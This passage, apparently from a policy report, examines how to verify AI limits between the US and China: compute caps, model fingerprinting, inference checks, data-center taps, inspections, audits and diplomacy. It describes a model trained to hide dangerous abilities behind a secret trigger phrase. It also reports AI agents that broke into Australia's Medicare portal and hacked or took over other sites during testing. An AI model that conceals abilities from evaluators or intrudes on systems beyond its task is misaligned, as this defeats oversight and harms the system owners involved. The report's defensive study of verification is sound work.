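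A joint commission that acts by consensus would have trouble changing the cap in either direction. The parties could instead write into the agreement a schedule that lowers the cap every year unless both agree to stop it, though they would have to guess the pace of progress in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could also slow the cap's erosion by limiting chip production and perhaps the most compute-intensive experiments on new algorithms. These limits would be costly, and it might be better to use verification to allow time to build defences against each new ability before it spreads.

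*How to Catch a GPU* is more optimistic about declared chips than about hidden ones. It argues that a falling threshold does not by itself weaken the monitoring of declared sites, because inspectors watch each chip individually and can, in the worst case, have the site switched off. But watching each chip is enough only if the monitoring is very precise. As the threshold falls, a violator needs less compute, while a 5% error lets it hide as much as before. Switching off a site is a technically reliable fallback, but under an agreement without sanctions the host has to do it voluntarily.

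### If the host stops cooperating halfway

Suppose the host expels the inspectors on day 15 of the declared 30-day run. What the other party still has depends on where it kept the records:

| Method | What the other party keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Signed logs** | Certificates that the host has already handed over, whose signatures it can still check | Logs still on the chips, and any later certificates |
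| **Traffic samples** | Verdicts from analyses already completed | Samples still in the taps, and probably the data on the trusted cluster |
| **Hashes at the edge** | All hashes received up to day 15 | The data behind them, which only the host has |
| **Analog sensors** | Readings collected by the last visit | Everything recorded since then |
| **Re-execution** | Results for the stretches already tested | Access to the remaining checkpoints |

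The hashes don't reveal what the host did in the first 15 days, but they limit what it can claim later. If it returns to the agreement after six months, it must produce data that match the old hashes, so it can't substitute falsified records. It can still say it has lost the data.

For the sensors, Baker and colleagues recommend following the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors read devices on site under the host's supervision. This protects secrets, but only the host has the newest readings until the next inspection. Sending a daily total of chip-hours to the other party would reveal little and preserve most of the evidence. For re-execution, requiring the host to send a hash of each checkpoint as soon as it is saved would do the same.

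Some designs would go further and make the chips slow down unless they regularly received a new licence. If the other party issued the licences, it could penalise the host by withholding them, which an agreement without sanctions rules out. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which the host issues its own licences from a few known chips while the other party watches. If the host stopped cooperating, the data center would keep running, but the other party could no longer observe the licensing or anything else there.

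The chip count is then the most useful evidence left. The 20,000 chips in the example would need about four years to reach the cap at their declared speed. Even at peak speed they would need nearly ten months, so the other party has time to argue about access in the commission. A site with a million chips could reach it in 29 days at the declared speed, or in about six days at peak speed.

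## Checking which models are deployed and how

A company can keep all its training runs below the cap and still break the testing duty. For example, it could submit model A for testing and, after A passes, serve its customers with model B, which nobody outside the company has examined. To detect this, the other party needs a record of exactly which model was tested and a way to identify the model the company's customers are using.

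### Fixing the model and testing it

The company can start by hashing the file that holds model A's weights. This produces a fingerprint of perhaps 64 characters, which cryptographers call a commitment. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can recover the weights from it, so the company can safely give it to the other party. *Sable* (2026), a proposal for proving cryptographically how an AI produced an answer, also starts from weights fixed by a public commitment.

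Companies often compress a model before deployment by storing each weight with fewer digits, which is known as quantization. The compressed model may behave almost identically to the original, but its fingerprint is completely different, so the company should test and fingerprint the version it will run. Retraining also changes the fingerprint, so the agreement has to specify how much retraining requires a new test. Otherwise, a company that adjusts its model every week will need a test every week.

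A deployed product also includes standing instructions, filters that block dangerous requests, and tools such as a web browser. Model A might be harmless in a chat window but much less safe with access to a laboratory's ordering system. If the test result depends on these parts, the company needs to fingerprint them too.

The test could run on a trusted cluster. The company loads the weights. Software that both sides have inspected then checks that the weights' fingerprint matches the registered one. The inspectors load their questions, the model answers them, and only an agreed result leaves the cluster. The inspectors never see the weights, and they can keep their questions secret from the company. Secrecy is useful because some questions may concern weapons, and because a company that knew the questions could train its model to give reassuring answers. Baker and colleagues point out that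 once inspectors can establish which model, data and code a company used, they can run any tests the parties have agreed on.

A determined cheat could train model A to hide a dangerous ability unless the user types a secret phrase. The model would then pass its test and go into service with unchanged weights, so its fingerprint would match. Inspectors could retrain a copy on the trusted cluster to try to draw out hidden abilities, or look through samples of real use for suspicious answers, but neither method is guaranteed to find the phrase.

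### Recognising the model in service

A customer who sends a question to an AI service gets back only text. *Sable* points out that the customer can't tell from this text which model wrote it or whether the company compressed the model's weights more than it advertised.

A cryptographic proof would be the best evidence but, as with training, it takes a lot of computation. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needed about 13 minutes to prove one calculation step of a model with 13 billion weights. A model takes one such step for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days.

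Repeating a sample of answers takes less computing. Inspectors pick some recorded answers at random, the company sends their full records to the trusted cluster, and the cluster checks whether model A would have written the same text. Sampling suits a rule about wide deployment. As with training records, 100 random checks would almost certainly include an answer from model B if it wrote 5% of them. These checks would miss a model that writes one answer in a million, but the rule is not aimed at such limited use.

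#### Why identical questions get different answers

An honest company may fail a simple comparison, because the rounding that makes training runs hard to repeat exactly also affects a model's answers. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can get different results for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 depending on the order in which it adds them. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds to 100, adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101.

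AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can affect how the results are rounded. That order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chips are handling together. The differences are usually too small to matter, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one scores higher, and all the later text may then change too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model set to always choose the highest-scoring token was asked the same question 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers.

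A company that had switched models could blame rounding for every mismatch. Inspectors therefore need to know how much difference rounding can really cause.

#### Comparing token by token

Most services also add deliberate randomness, so that answers vary. The computer generates the random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and anyone with the seed can generate them again. Let $s_i$ be the model's score for token $i$, $g_i$ the random number for that token, and $T$ the temperature, a setting that controls the amount of randomness. One common method picks the token with the highest value of

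$$s_i + T g_i.$$

Karvonen and colleagues use this to measure how far a reported token $a$ is from the token $b$ that the inspectors' own calculation picks:

$$\text{gap} = (s_b + T g_b) - (s_a + T g_a).$$

The gap is zero when the tokens match and usually small when rounding has changed the choice between two nearly tied tokens. Inspectors average the gap over many tokens and raise an alarm if the average is larger than computers produce when running the declared model. They feed the finished answer into the model all at once, which is faster than generating it again. The company must not choose the seed, because that would give it some control over the text.

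In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The detector had to detect several faults while raising false alarms on at most 1% of honest batches. With 300 tokens, it scored above 0.999 at recognising weights compressed to four bits each, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Compression of the model's working memory of the conversation was harder to recognise, typically requiring 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

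Mixed hardware made detection harder. When a 30-billion-parameter model ran on two generations of Nvidia chips, the basic detector could not reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from the declared 1.0. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps largely solved this.

These are good results, but the faults tested were compression, wrong seeds and wrong sampling settings, on models of 8 to 30 billion weights. A completely different model should be easier to recognise because it would keep choosing different tokens, but a lightly retrained copy of model A might choose the same token nearly every time. The published error rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the tests would catch the substitution that inspectors would probably worry about most.

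Inspectors need fewer tokens if the company also records some of the model's internal numbers. With these, Karvonen and colleagues detected four-bit compression from two tokens. However, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) warns that matching internal numbers do not prove that the model wrote the text. The company could have model B write an answer, run that answer through model A and submit A's numbers. The token comparison detects this substitution, because model A with the agreed seed would have picked different tokens.

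#### Getting every bit to match

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that inspectors don't need to tolerate rounding differences. He repeated calculations with several families of models on Nvidia chips and got bit-for-bit identical results as long as he kept the type of chip, the software, the weights, the division of work between chips and the number of simultaneous requests the same. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order the chips finished computing them.

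If a company logged these conditions, it could therefore no longer blame mismatched results on rounding. The rounding would also be useful evidence, because secretly handling extra requests alongside the declared ones would change the batch size and often the last digits of the results.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates Nvidia's rounding on ordinary processors. In one test on part of a model with four billion weights, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. This could help two countries that don't trust each other's chips. Imitating a chip is slow, but inspectors repeat so little that they can afford it. Checking 3,200 answers of 6,000 tokens each, from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, takes about

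$$2 \times 10^{11} \times 3{,}200 \times 6{,}000 \approx 3.8 \times 10^{18}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Even if imitating another chip multiplied this by 10,000, as the expert quoted earlier estimated, a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips could finish in a little over a day.

Nobody has shown this for Huawei's chips. The imitation program also does not yet handle models that send each token through only some of their parts, as most frontier models do. Cankaya expects that adding support for these models will need no new kinds of arithmetic.

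### Recording everything that leaves the building

All these checks fail if the company can keep model B's answers out of the records that inspectors sample from. The tap at the edge of the data center, proposed by Cankaya and colleagues in June 2026 and introduced above, is meant to prevent this by hashing all traffic in and out before anyone knows which records the inspectors will request.

Besides hashing, the device uses a component called an active warden to stop a company from hiding data in its internet traffic. Internet messages carry technical fields, such as connection numbers, that a sender can often fill in freely, so the warden overwrites them with random numbers. If one country alone chose the numbers, it could use them to send its own hidden messages, so both contribute. Each country commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. The warden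 also holds messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because a sender could otherwise signal by varying the pauses between them.

Once the company produces the data behind a hash, the trusted cluster can recompute the answers with model A. The device itself proves only what went in and out, not that the declared model passed its tests.

Storage would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a company running a cluster of 100,000 chips that sends out 200 million tokens a second would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes of text a year. The disks would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. The estimate is deliberately high because it assumes that every token is sent in its own bulky message.

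Sending tokens one at a time would also weaken confidentiality, because the other party could hash every likely short message and look for matches. A single specialised chip could crack meaningful sequences of fewer than about seven tokens in a month, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many messages together.

The only working version so far is a software simulation that handled about 39 million bits a second, and the example cluster would send roughly 8,000 times as much. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans traffic at 100 billion bits a second, which makes the gap seem easier to close. The whole design still needs to be tested by people trying to break its security.

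Some hidden channels would remain. A company could encode data by stopping answers at chosen points and blaming hardware failures, which might carry about 1,000 bits a day from a cluster of 200,000 chips. Rounding differences in the answers could carry far more, so the exact matching described above would make the device much more useful. Both countries would also have to make sure the building had no other way to send data out, such as a radio transmitter or signals along the power line.

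### Use inside the company

A model used only by its developer is harder to check than a public service, because the other party can't buy access to it and see what it does. Such a model might write software or plan experiments for months without sending much data out of the building, so a device monitoring traffic in and out would record little. Inspectors would have to tap the internal network or account for all the chip time as they would when looking for hidden training.

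It is also unclear when internal use becomes wide deployment. In autumn 2026, OpenAI was using around 7,000 dedicated chips to help its models search company data for incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If that search lasted several months, it would count as large-scale use under the hardware measure Baker and colleagues propose, even though no customer would have interacted with the models. Counting chips avoids arguing over who the users are, but it may also count work that makes AI safer as large-scale use.

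Companies have a fair reason to resist these checks, because records of public use contain customers' questions and records of internal use may reveal the company's next product. This makes honest companies more likely to refuse access, so a refusal is weaker evidence of a violation.

### Models with published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, inspectors can test the model without a trusted cluster. They can also check a company that offers it to customers. But the developer no longer knows who is running the model or what they have changed.

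Companies that say they offer the same model may run it differently. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation of companies serving Kimi K2, a published Chinese model, in which some matched a reference version's use of tools only 61 to 72% of the time. Those differences may have been unintentional. A user can also retrain a model to remove a safeguard, and the altered copy will have a new fingerprint that isn't on any list of tested models.

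The parties could treat publishing a model's weights as wide deployment and require the tests beforehand. That would put the duty on one developer instead of thousands of users. The tests would have to include attempts to retrain the model for harmful purposes, because somebody will probably try. If inspectors discover a danger later, the developer can stop distributing the weights but can't recall copies already downloaded. Large data centers in the two countries would still have to declare which version they run. The agreement wouldn't cover small users or those in other countries.

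### Incident reports

A government can require incident reports without building any of this equipment. A developer would tell the authorities if its model caused harm or did something unintended. The report could include the model's fingerprint so the commission can check whether the model had passed its tests.

The Australian Medicare case shows how much such a system depends on the developer noticing an incident. An OpenAI agent, a model that can take actions such as browsing websites, was researching public medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had accessed "both public and non-public files" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He said no personal information was believed to have been accessed.

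The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the agent got in on 18 June 2026, that OpenAI learned of it in August, and that the company told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August. By those dates, OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 30 to report it to the government.

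The two delays have different remedies. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, Information Age reported. If the law had required a report within two days of discovery, the government would have heard after 56 days instead of 84. No reporting deadline could have removed the first 54 days, which passed before the company made the discovery.

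OpenAI found the breach while reviewing its training incidents, after the news that its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Australian government had not noticed the breach either. Albanese said the investigation would also cover why official systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

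Better monitoring seems to help with reporting. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI has begun watching models in real time during tests, with an alarm for improper use of the internet. OpenAI then told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. One case is weak evidence, but it fits the view that a duty to report needs to come with a duty to monitor.

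The Medicare case also shows a gap in the sample rule. The model broke in while OpenAI was still evaluating it before release, so a duty to test before wide deployment would not have prevented the breach. The agreement would need separate rules for containing models during testing.

Companies may also stay silent about incidents they know of. Fortune (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki site and how OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It also said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

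Australia plans to require AI companies by law to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. Albanese announced the plan in November 2026, and his government intends to introduce a bill in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The official recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), asks the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. Until a law takes effect, notifying the government is voluntary, as OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge.

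Between two states, an incident report has to go from the company to its own government and then to the other government, perhaps through the planned US-China incident channel. A company may also tell its government that nothing has happened, which could mean that its models behaved well, that nobody looked or that somebody decided not to tell. KBC reported that Anthropic told the Australian inquiry it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. The commission could require every report of no incidents to include such details, so that the other party can at least judge how hard the company looked.

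## Inspectors, company staff and intelligence services

A company's report that nothing went wrong is easier to believe if people from the other country can walk through its data center and talk to its staff. Inspections and interviews don't need much new technology, and Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often substitute for monitoring devices that don't exist yet.

### A visit to a data center

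If American inspectors wanted to visit a Chinese data center with 20,000 AI chips in 2,500 servers, they might have to give 32 hours' notice, as under New START. In that time the host could hardly remove 2,500 servers unseen, but it could stop a forbidden training run and delete the files in minutes. Cutting the notice to six hours wouldn't help much, so evidence of what the chips were doing has to be on record before anyone announces a visit.

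The host examines the inspectors' equipment before they enter, since a harmless-looking meter could also record a company's secrets. The inspectors compare the building with its floor plan. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear plants during construction to check that nobody adds hidden rooms or pipes. In a data center, inspectors would look for hidden rooms full of chips, and for power cables or generators that bypass the meters.

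Inspectors check serial numbers against the registry by having the host open a random sample of servers. Reading the numbers off a screen would be much quicker, but then the inspectors would have to trust the host's software.

They can then close the servers with seals that show whether anyone has opened them since. The seals don't prevent theft, but Ansari argues that revealing tampering is the right standard for equipment that a state might attack, and that nobody should expect hardware to be tamper-proof. However, servers also have to be opened for repairs. If technicians have to open one server in twenty each year, this site will have 125 broken seals a year, or about one every three days, and somebody will have to check each one to rule out theft.

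The inspectors' cameras can show that the technician only replaced a fan. Scher and Thiergart would also use them to see whether anyone changes the network connections. Inspectors would review the recordings, like the sensor readings, only when they visit.

Records are useful mainly for finding contradictions, such as a full month's electricity bill for a hall that was supposedly idle. Ansari notes that cloud companies already log chip types, chip-hours, power and network use for billing. However, these records come from the company under inspection, and he points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on self-reported compute without an independent technical check. Some claims also deserve questioning simply because they are odd, as in Baker and colleagues' example of an AI company that says it used $1 billion worth of compute on weather simulations.

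#### Managed access

The company will want limits on all this. Under managed access, the two governments agree in advance what inspectors may find out and what the host may cover up. Russian officers, for example, could cover their warheads as long as the Americans could still count them. A data center might switch off its screens and hang sheets over another customer's racks. If the agreed question is whether a particular chip is in a particular rack, inspectors don't need to study the cabling, which could reveal how the company trains its models.

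The host may keep some rooms closed to inspectors, perhaps because they hold an intelligence agency's servers. It could then let inspectors measure each room's power supply from outside. If the supply can deliver only 50 kilowatts, the room can't be running more than about fifty H100s. The rules should require the host to offer a check like this for every room it keeps closed, because otherwise it could block a whole inspection by closing one room after another.

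After these checks, the inspectors know that the chips are there and have power. They can't tell by looking whether the chips are training a forbidden model, training a permitted one or answering customers' questions. They also can't see whether somebody has copied a model's weights. Their chip count is accurate only for the day of the visit, and Scher and Thiergart worry that a host could move chips and use them elsewhere between routine visits.

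### Living outside the factory gates

The INF Treaty closed this kind of gap by having inspectors live next to the factory. On 2 July 1988, 24 Americans arrived at the missile plant in Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city, and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at a plant in Magna, Utah, according to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Each side could keep up to 30 people at the other's plant for up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence and check what left through the gates at any hour, but they couldn't enter the plant.

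Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the SS-25, which was legal and looked very similar from outside. The clearest difference was the length of the second stage, which was 3.07 metres on the SS-25 and 2.87 metres on the SS-20. The Americans had to detect this 20-centimetre difference while the missile was in a closed canister inside a rail car. They could weigh and measure the cars and take images of the contents, and eight times a year they could pick a missile and have its canister opened.

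The Magna plant had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. The United States offered it for inspection largely to make the arrangement reciprocal. FAS reports that Soviet inspectors there checked any vehicle carrying a missile stage or a load above an agreed size. The two team chiefs at Magna met weekly and settled minor problems themselves, while larger ones went to the INF commission in Geneva.

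#### The X-ray dispute

The worst dispute was over CargoScan, the American X-ray machine at Votkinsk. A year into the treaty, it wasn't working because the Soviets still had to approve its documents, finish its building and agree on how to operate it. The Moscow Times (2015) recounts that Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty used the delay to argue that peace could not be verified.

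CargoScan was ready in early 1990, but Soviet officials objected over radiation safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of the tapes. On 1 March a missile left the plant by rail, and the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. The Americans watched the rail car in a shed for eight days. On 9 March the Soviets took it away and sent out two more missiles unscanned. The American commander had the first canister opened, and Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart. Experts from both capitals then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes to the procedures. The machine was running by the end of March.

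That is much faster than the Krasnoyarsk dispute, which took six years to settle. It probably helped that people from both sides were standing beside the same rail car, so nobody could dispute what had happened, and that opening the canister gave the Americans another way to check. If the missiles were legal, as seems likely, the Soviets also had little reason to hold out. A host with something to hide could have used the same technical objections to stall for much longer.

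FAS notes that the break-up of the Soviet Union did not affect monitoring by the resident inspectors. DTRA's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from a US defence agency, gives 31 May 2001 as the date INF monitoring ended at both plants. By then the Americans at Votkinsk were also working under START, which didn't allow X-rays but let them record the identification number of every missile that came out. Russia had a similar right at a plant in Promontory, Utah, but lost it in April 2001, after the United States stopped making the missile monitored there. In 2007 there were still American monitors in Russia but no Russian ones in the United States. A US-China agreement could become lopsided in the same way if the right to post inspectors depended on what a site was doing at the time.

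#### Could inspectors live at data centers?

Scher and Thiergart cite the START arrangements as a precedent for data centers. They think the fences and cameras that most sites already have would probably be enough if both countries could monitor them, and that this could work within two years.

A team at the loading dock would keep the chip count up to date, but it would be less useful than the team that watched the gate of the missile plant at Votkinsk. An SS-20 missile had to leave through the gate in a large rail car. A model can be sent out over a cable, and someone could carry out a few AI chips in a rucksack, though not 20,000. Placing 30 inspectors at each of 60 data centers would also take 1,800 people for one country alone. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving AI chips into fewer buildings, where companies could still own and use them.

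### Asking the staff

Building a large AI model takes many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The companies define "contributor" differently, and the lists probably omit many who would notice a violation, such as those who build and maintain the data centers.

In an interview, inspectors could ask an engineer which project she worked on, for how long and on which cluster, and compare her answers with those of her colleagues. The agreement would limit the questions so that she wouldn't have to reveal trade secrets. A group can rehearse a false story, but ten people would find it hard to give consistent answers about details they hadn't rehearsed. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how reliable interviews are. More reliable lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing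 them because governments could abuse them.

An engineer can also expose a violation she doesn't know about. Suppose her company declares a 30-day training run that she remembers working on for three months. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees use a supervised computer to read the declarations about their own work, with the screen hidden from both governments' representatives. She could then report whether the declaration matches what she knows, without handing over any code.

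The more people a violation needs, the harder it is to keep secret. If 300 people each have an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 95%, by the formula used earlier for sampling warheads. With 20 carefully chosen people and a 0.1% chance each, it is 2%. A government that plans a violation will therefore try to involve only a few carefully chosen people, which will be easier if AI does more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to train the AI systems that do this work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Somebody would then have to remove that training, and that person could also report the violation.

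#### When the state is the violator

Ordinary whistleblower schemes protect employees from their employers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, offers informants 10 to 30% of the fines they help to bring in. These schemes rely on courts and police that the employer doesn't control. If the state itself is hiding the training run, an engineer who reports it is accusing the party that runs the courts and police, and the state may treat her conversation with a foreign inspector as spying. Someone on a secret government project therefore has far more to fear than the OpenAI employees who could speak anonymously to Reuters about the wiki incident.

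Encrypted messages won't protect an employee who reports a violation if a camera is recording her desk or the state has compromised her computer. Baker and colleagues therefore want relevant employees to make regular, compulsory visits of equal length to a building secured by the verifier, so that nobody attracts attention by going or by staying longer. The state could send only loyal staff. Inspectors could check the list of employees against published research and social media, and an impostor might reveal the deception, but a small secret team could be kept off the list.

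An employee who reports a hidden training run is still in danger after she leaves the building. If only three engineers knew about the run and the other government raises it a week later, her own government has just three suspects. Asylum is a good offer if she can leave the country with her family. Money may tempt people to invent accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for reports that can be independently confirmed.

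### What intelligence services add

Spies can look for the people and places that a host keeps away from inspectors. They intercept messages, break into computers and recruit officials. Baker and colleagues think that, among the methods that depend on people, spying may work without the host's cooperation. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services, and it took defectors to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme.

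Evading one verification method can make a violation easier to detect by another. A state could hide a data center from satellites by building it under water, but few companies know how to do that, and a foreign intelligence service could watch them or recruit one of their employees. A violator may, however, limit the secret to a few closely watched people. Better computer security around AI models would also keep out foreign services trying to check compliance. A host that discovers a break-in can't easily tell whether the intruder came to verify the agreement or to steal the model.

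#### Evidence that gives away its source

Suppose a Chinese official gives the Americans the minutes of a six-person meeting about a forbidden training run. If the American commissioner shows the minutes to the joint commission, China knows to investigate those six people, but if he withholds them, China can say he made up the accusation. Caution about sources helped to delay American complaints in the 1970s, even though most of the evidence then came from satellites and other technical systems rather than from people who could be arrested.

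A government can protect its source by using the minutes to decide where to look, then showing the commission only what inspectors find there. An inspection quota helps because the government can use one of its ordinary visits to inspect the site without saying why. The inspectors should also check several racks they don't care about, since walking straight to the right one would expose the source too. If satellite images show something relevant, such as new cooling equipment, the commissioner can ask about that instead.

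Sometimes a government has no other evidence it can safely disclose, and it has to choose between making its case and protecting its source. That choice is a little easier under an agreement without sanctions, because no vote on penalties depends on the evidence. The government can act on secret information once it is convinced itself, but keeping the information secret makes it harder to convince allies or to defend the response as lawful.

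### Four levels of audit

Private auditors could combine many of these methods. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far outsiders can rely on an audit of an AI company:

| Level | What auditors get | What they could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | A few weeks or months of testing the model from outside, plus some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | Now |
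| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months of work with internal records, samples of logs and staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| **AAL-3, high** | Years of access to all models, training data, compute records and relevant staff | Tampering with the monitoring system or the chip supply | Possibly early 2027 |
| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous checks by several independent teams, with unannounced inspections and chips taken apart for testing | Entirely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 |

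Brundage and colleagues judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They say their dates for both are uncertain and depend on significant investment starting soon.

The first two levels assume that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditors, but a rival government would want to know whether it is. Audits at these levels could still help a government supervise its own companies and catch honest mistakes, such as a developer counting one training run as two. An AAL-3 audit could in principle conclude that a company has made no undisclosed run above an agreed threshold, as a training cap requires. But Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party would not rely on it when the stakes are very high. They think that verifying US-China cooperation on AI safety may ultimately require AAL-4, and that governments would probably have to be involved.

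Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Their very rough estimates run from $300,000 for the simplest audit to several million dollars a year for the top two levels, while 20,000 chips at $30,000 each cost $600 million. The harder part is that AAL-4 relies on tamper-evident logs and chips that can prove what they ran, the same technology that is still missing for treaty verification. (Brundage also co-wrote the RAND paper by Baker and colleagues, so the two papers are not entirely independent opinions.)

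### If the host withdraws its consent

Almost everything here depends on the host's permission, and without sanctions nobody can make the host renew it:

| Method | What stops | What the other party still has |
|---|---|---|
| **Routine inspections** | All further visits | Old chip counts and serial numbers |
| **Seals and cameras** | Access to the seals and new recordings | Whatever inspectors learned at their last visit |
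| **Resident inspectors** | Monitoring at the gate | A record up to the day they left |
| **Interviews** | Meetings with staff | Earlier answers, which it can compare with new evidence |
| **Protected reporting** | Regular, safe contact | Reports from people who get out or take the risk |
| **Audits** | Access to the company | Past findings, which go out of date as models change |
| **Intelligence** | Nothing that relied on permission | Its satellites, intercepts and human sources |

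Intelligence is the only method that continues much as before, but it becomes harder to use because inspectors can no longer follow up tips and the government loses the routine visits that helped disguise where its information came from. Protected reporting continues only in a weak form, because an engineer who could once speak during a compulsory visit now has to find a foreign official on her own.

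One advantage of resident inspectors is that expelling them warns the other government. Under an inspection quota like New START's, a government that planned to refuse the next inspection could start a forbidden run nearly three weeks before anyone asked to visit. If it had to expel a resident team first, the other government would know the same day. The team could also report how many chips were in the building when it left and whether more had been arriving.

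## How a US-China commission could handle a suspected violation

The United States and China have no AI limits to verify yet. In 2026 they agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about accidents, and a joint commission would have to come from those talks.

### What the two governments have agreed

On 20 September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out American export controls on chips. Five days later the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House didn't specify when the channel would start, which incidents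 would call for a message, or what the message would contain.

Trump and Xi had rather different aims. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Trump as writing before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said that AI development should always stay under human control.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue aimed to guard against shared risks, prevent misunderstandings, compare ways of testing models before release and keep people in command of the technology (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). None of these aims limits what either country may build. In mid-November the channel still wasn't working. Sources told Reuters that the governments were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials, according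 to VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". That wording is broader and doesn't mention the military.

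A commission couldn't do much with this understanding, because there is no agreed text and nobody has defined a "major" operation. Even an officer who approves a computer's plan in two seconds arguably counts as involved.

Relations have since cooled. On 30 November, three US government bodies warned companies that doing business in China had become riskier, and the next day China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of "malicious smearing", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Trump and Xi are expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December. As of early December, neither government is known to have announced that the channel was working.

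The two governments also need incident reports to share through the channel. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, notes that no federal law requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. Chinese authorities have more power over companies, but several agencies share supervision and some lack technical skills. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks both governments would first have to require such reports at home. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and would probably need technical staff to do this work.

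The two governments would need a commission even if they had a working channel. American and Chinese experts warned in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) that if one country's AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the other government might have minutes to decide whether it was under attack. A channel would help in that case because the country whose system had gone wrong would badly want the other to know the truth. It would help less with a government hiding a training run, which wants to mislead the other and has weeks to do so.

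A current dispute shows what happens to accusations without a commission. On 8 September, three US agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the charge "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The two governments had no joint body to compare evidence, so the dispute has barely moved since.

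### Proposals for something stronger

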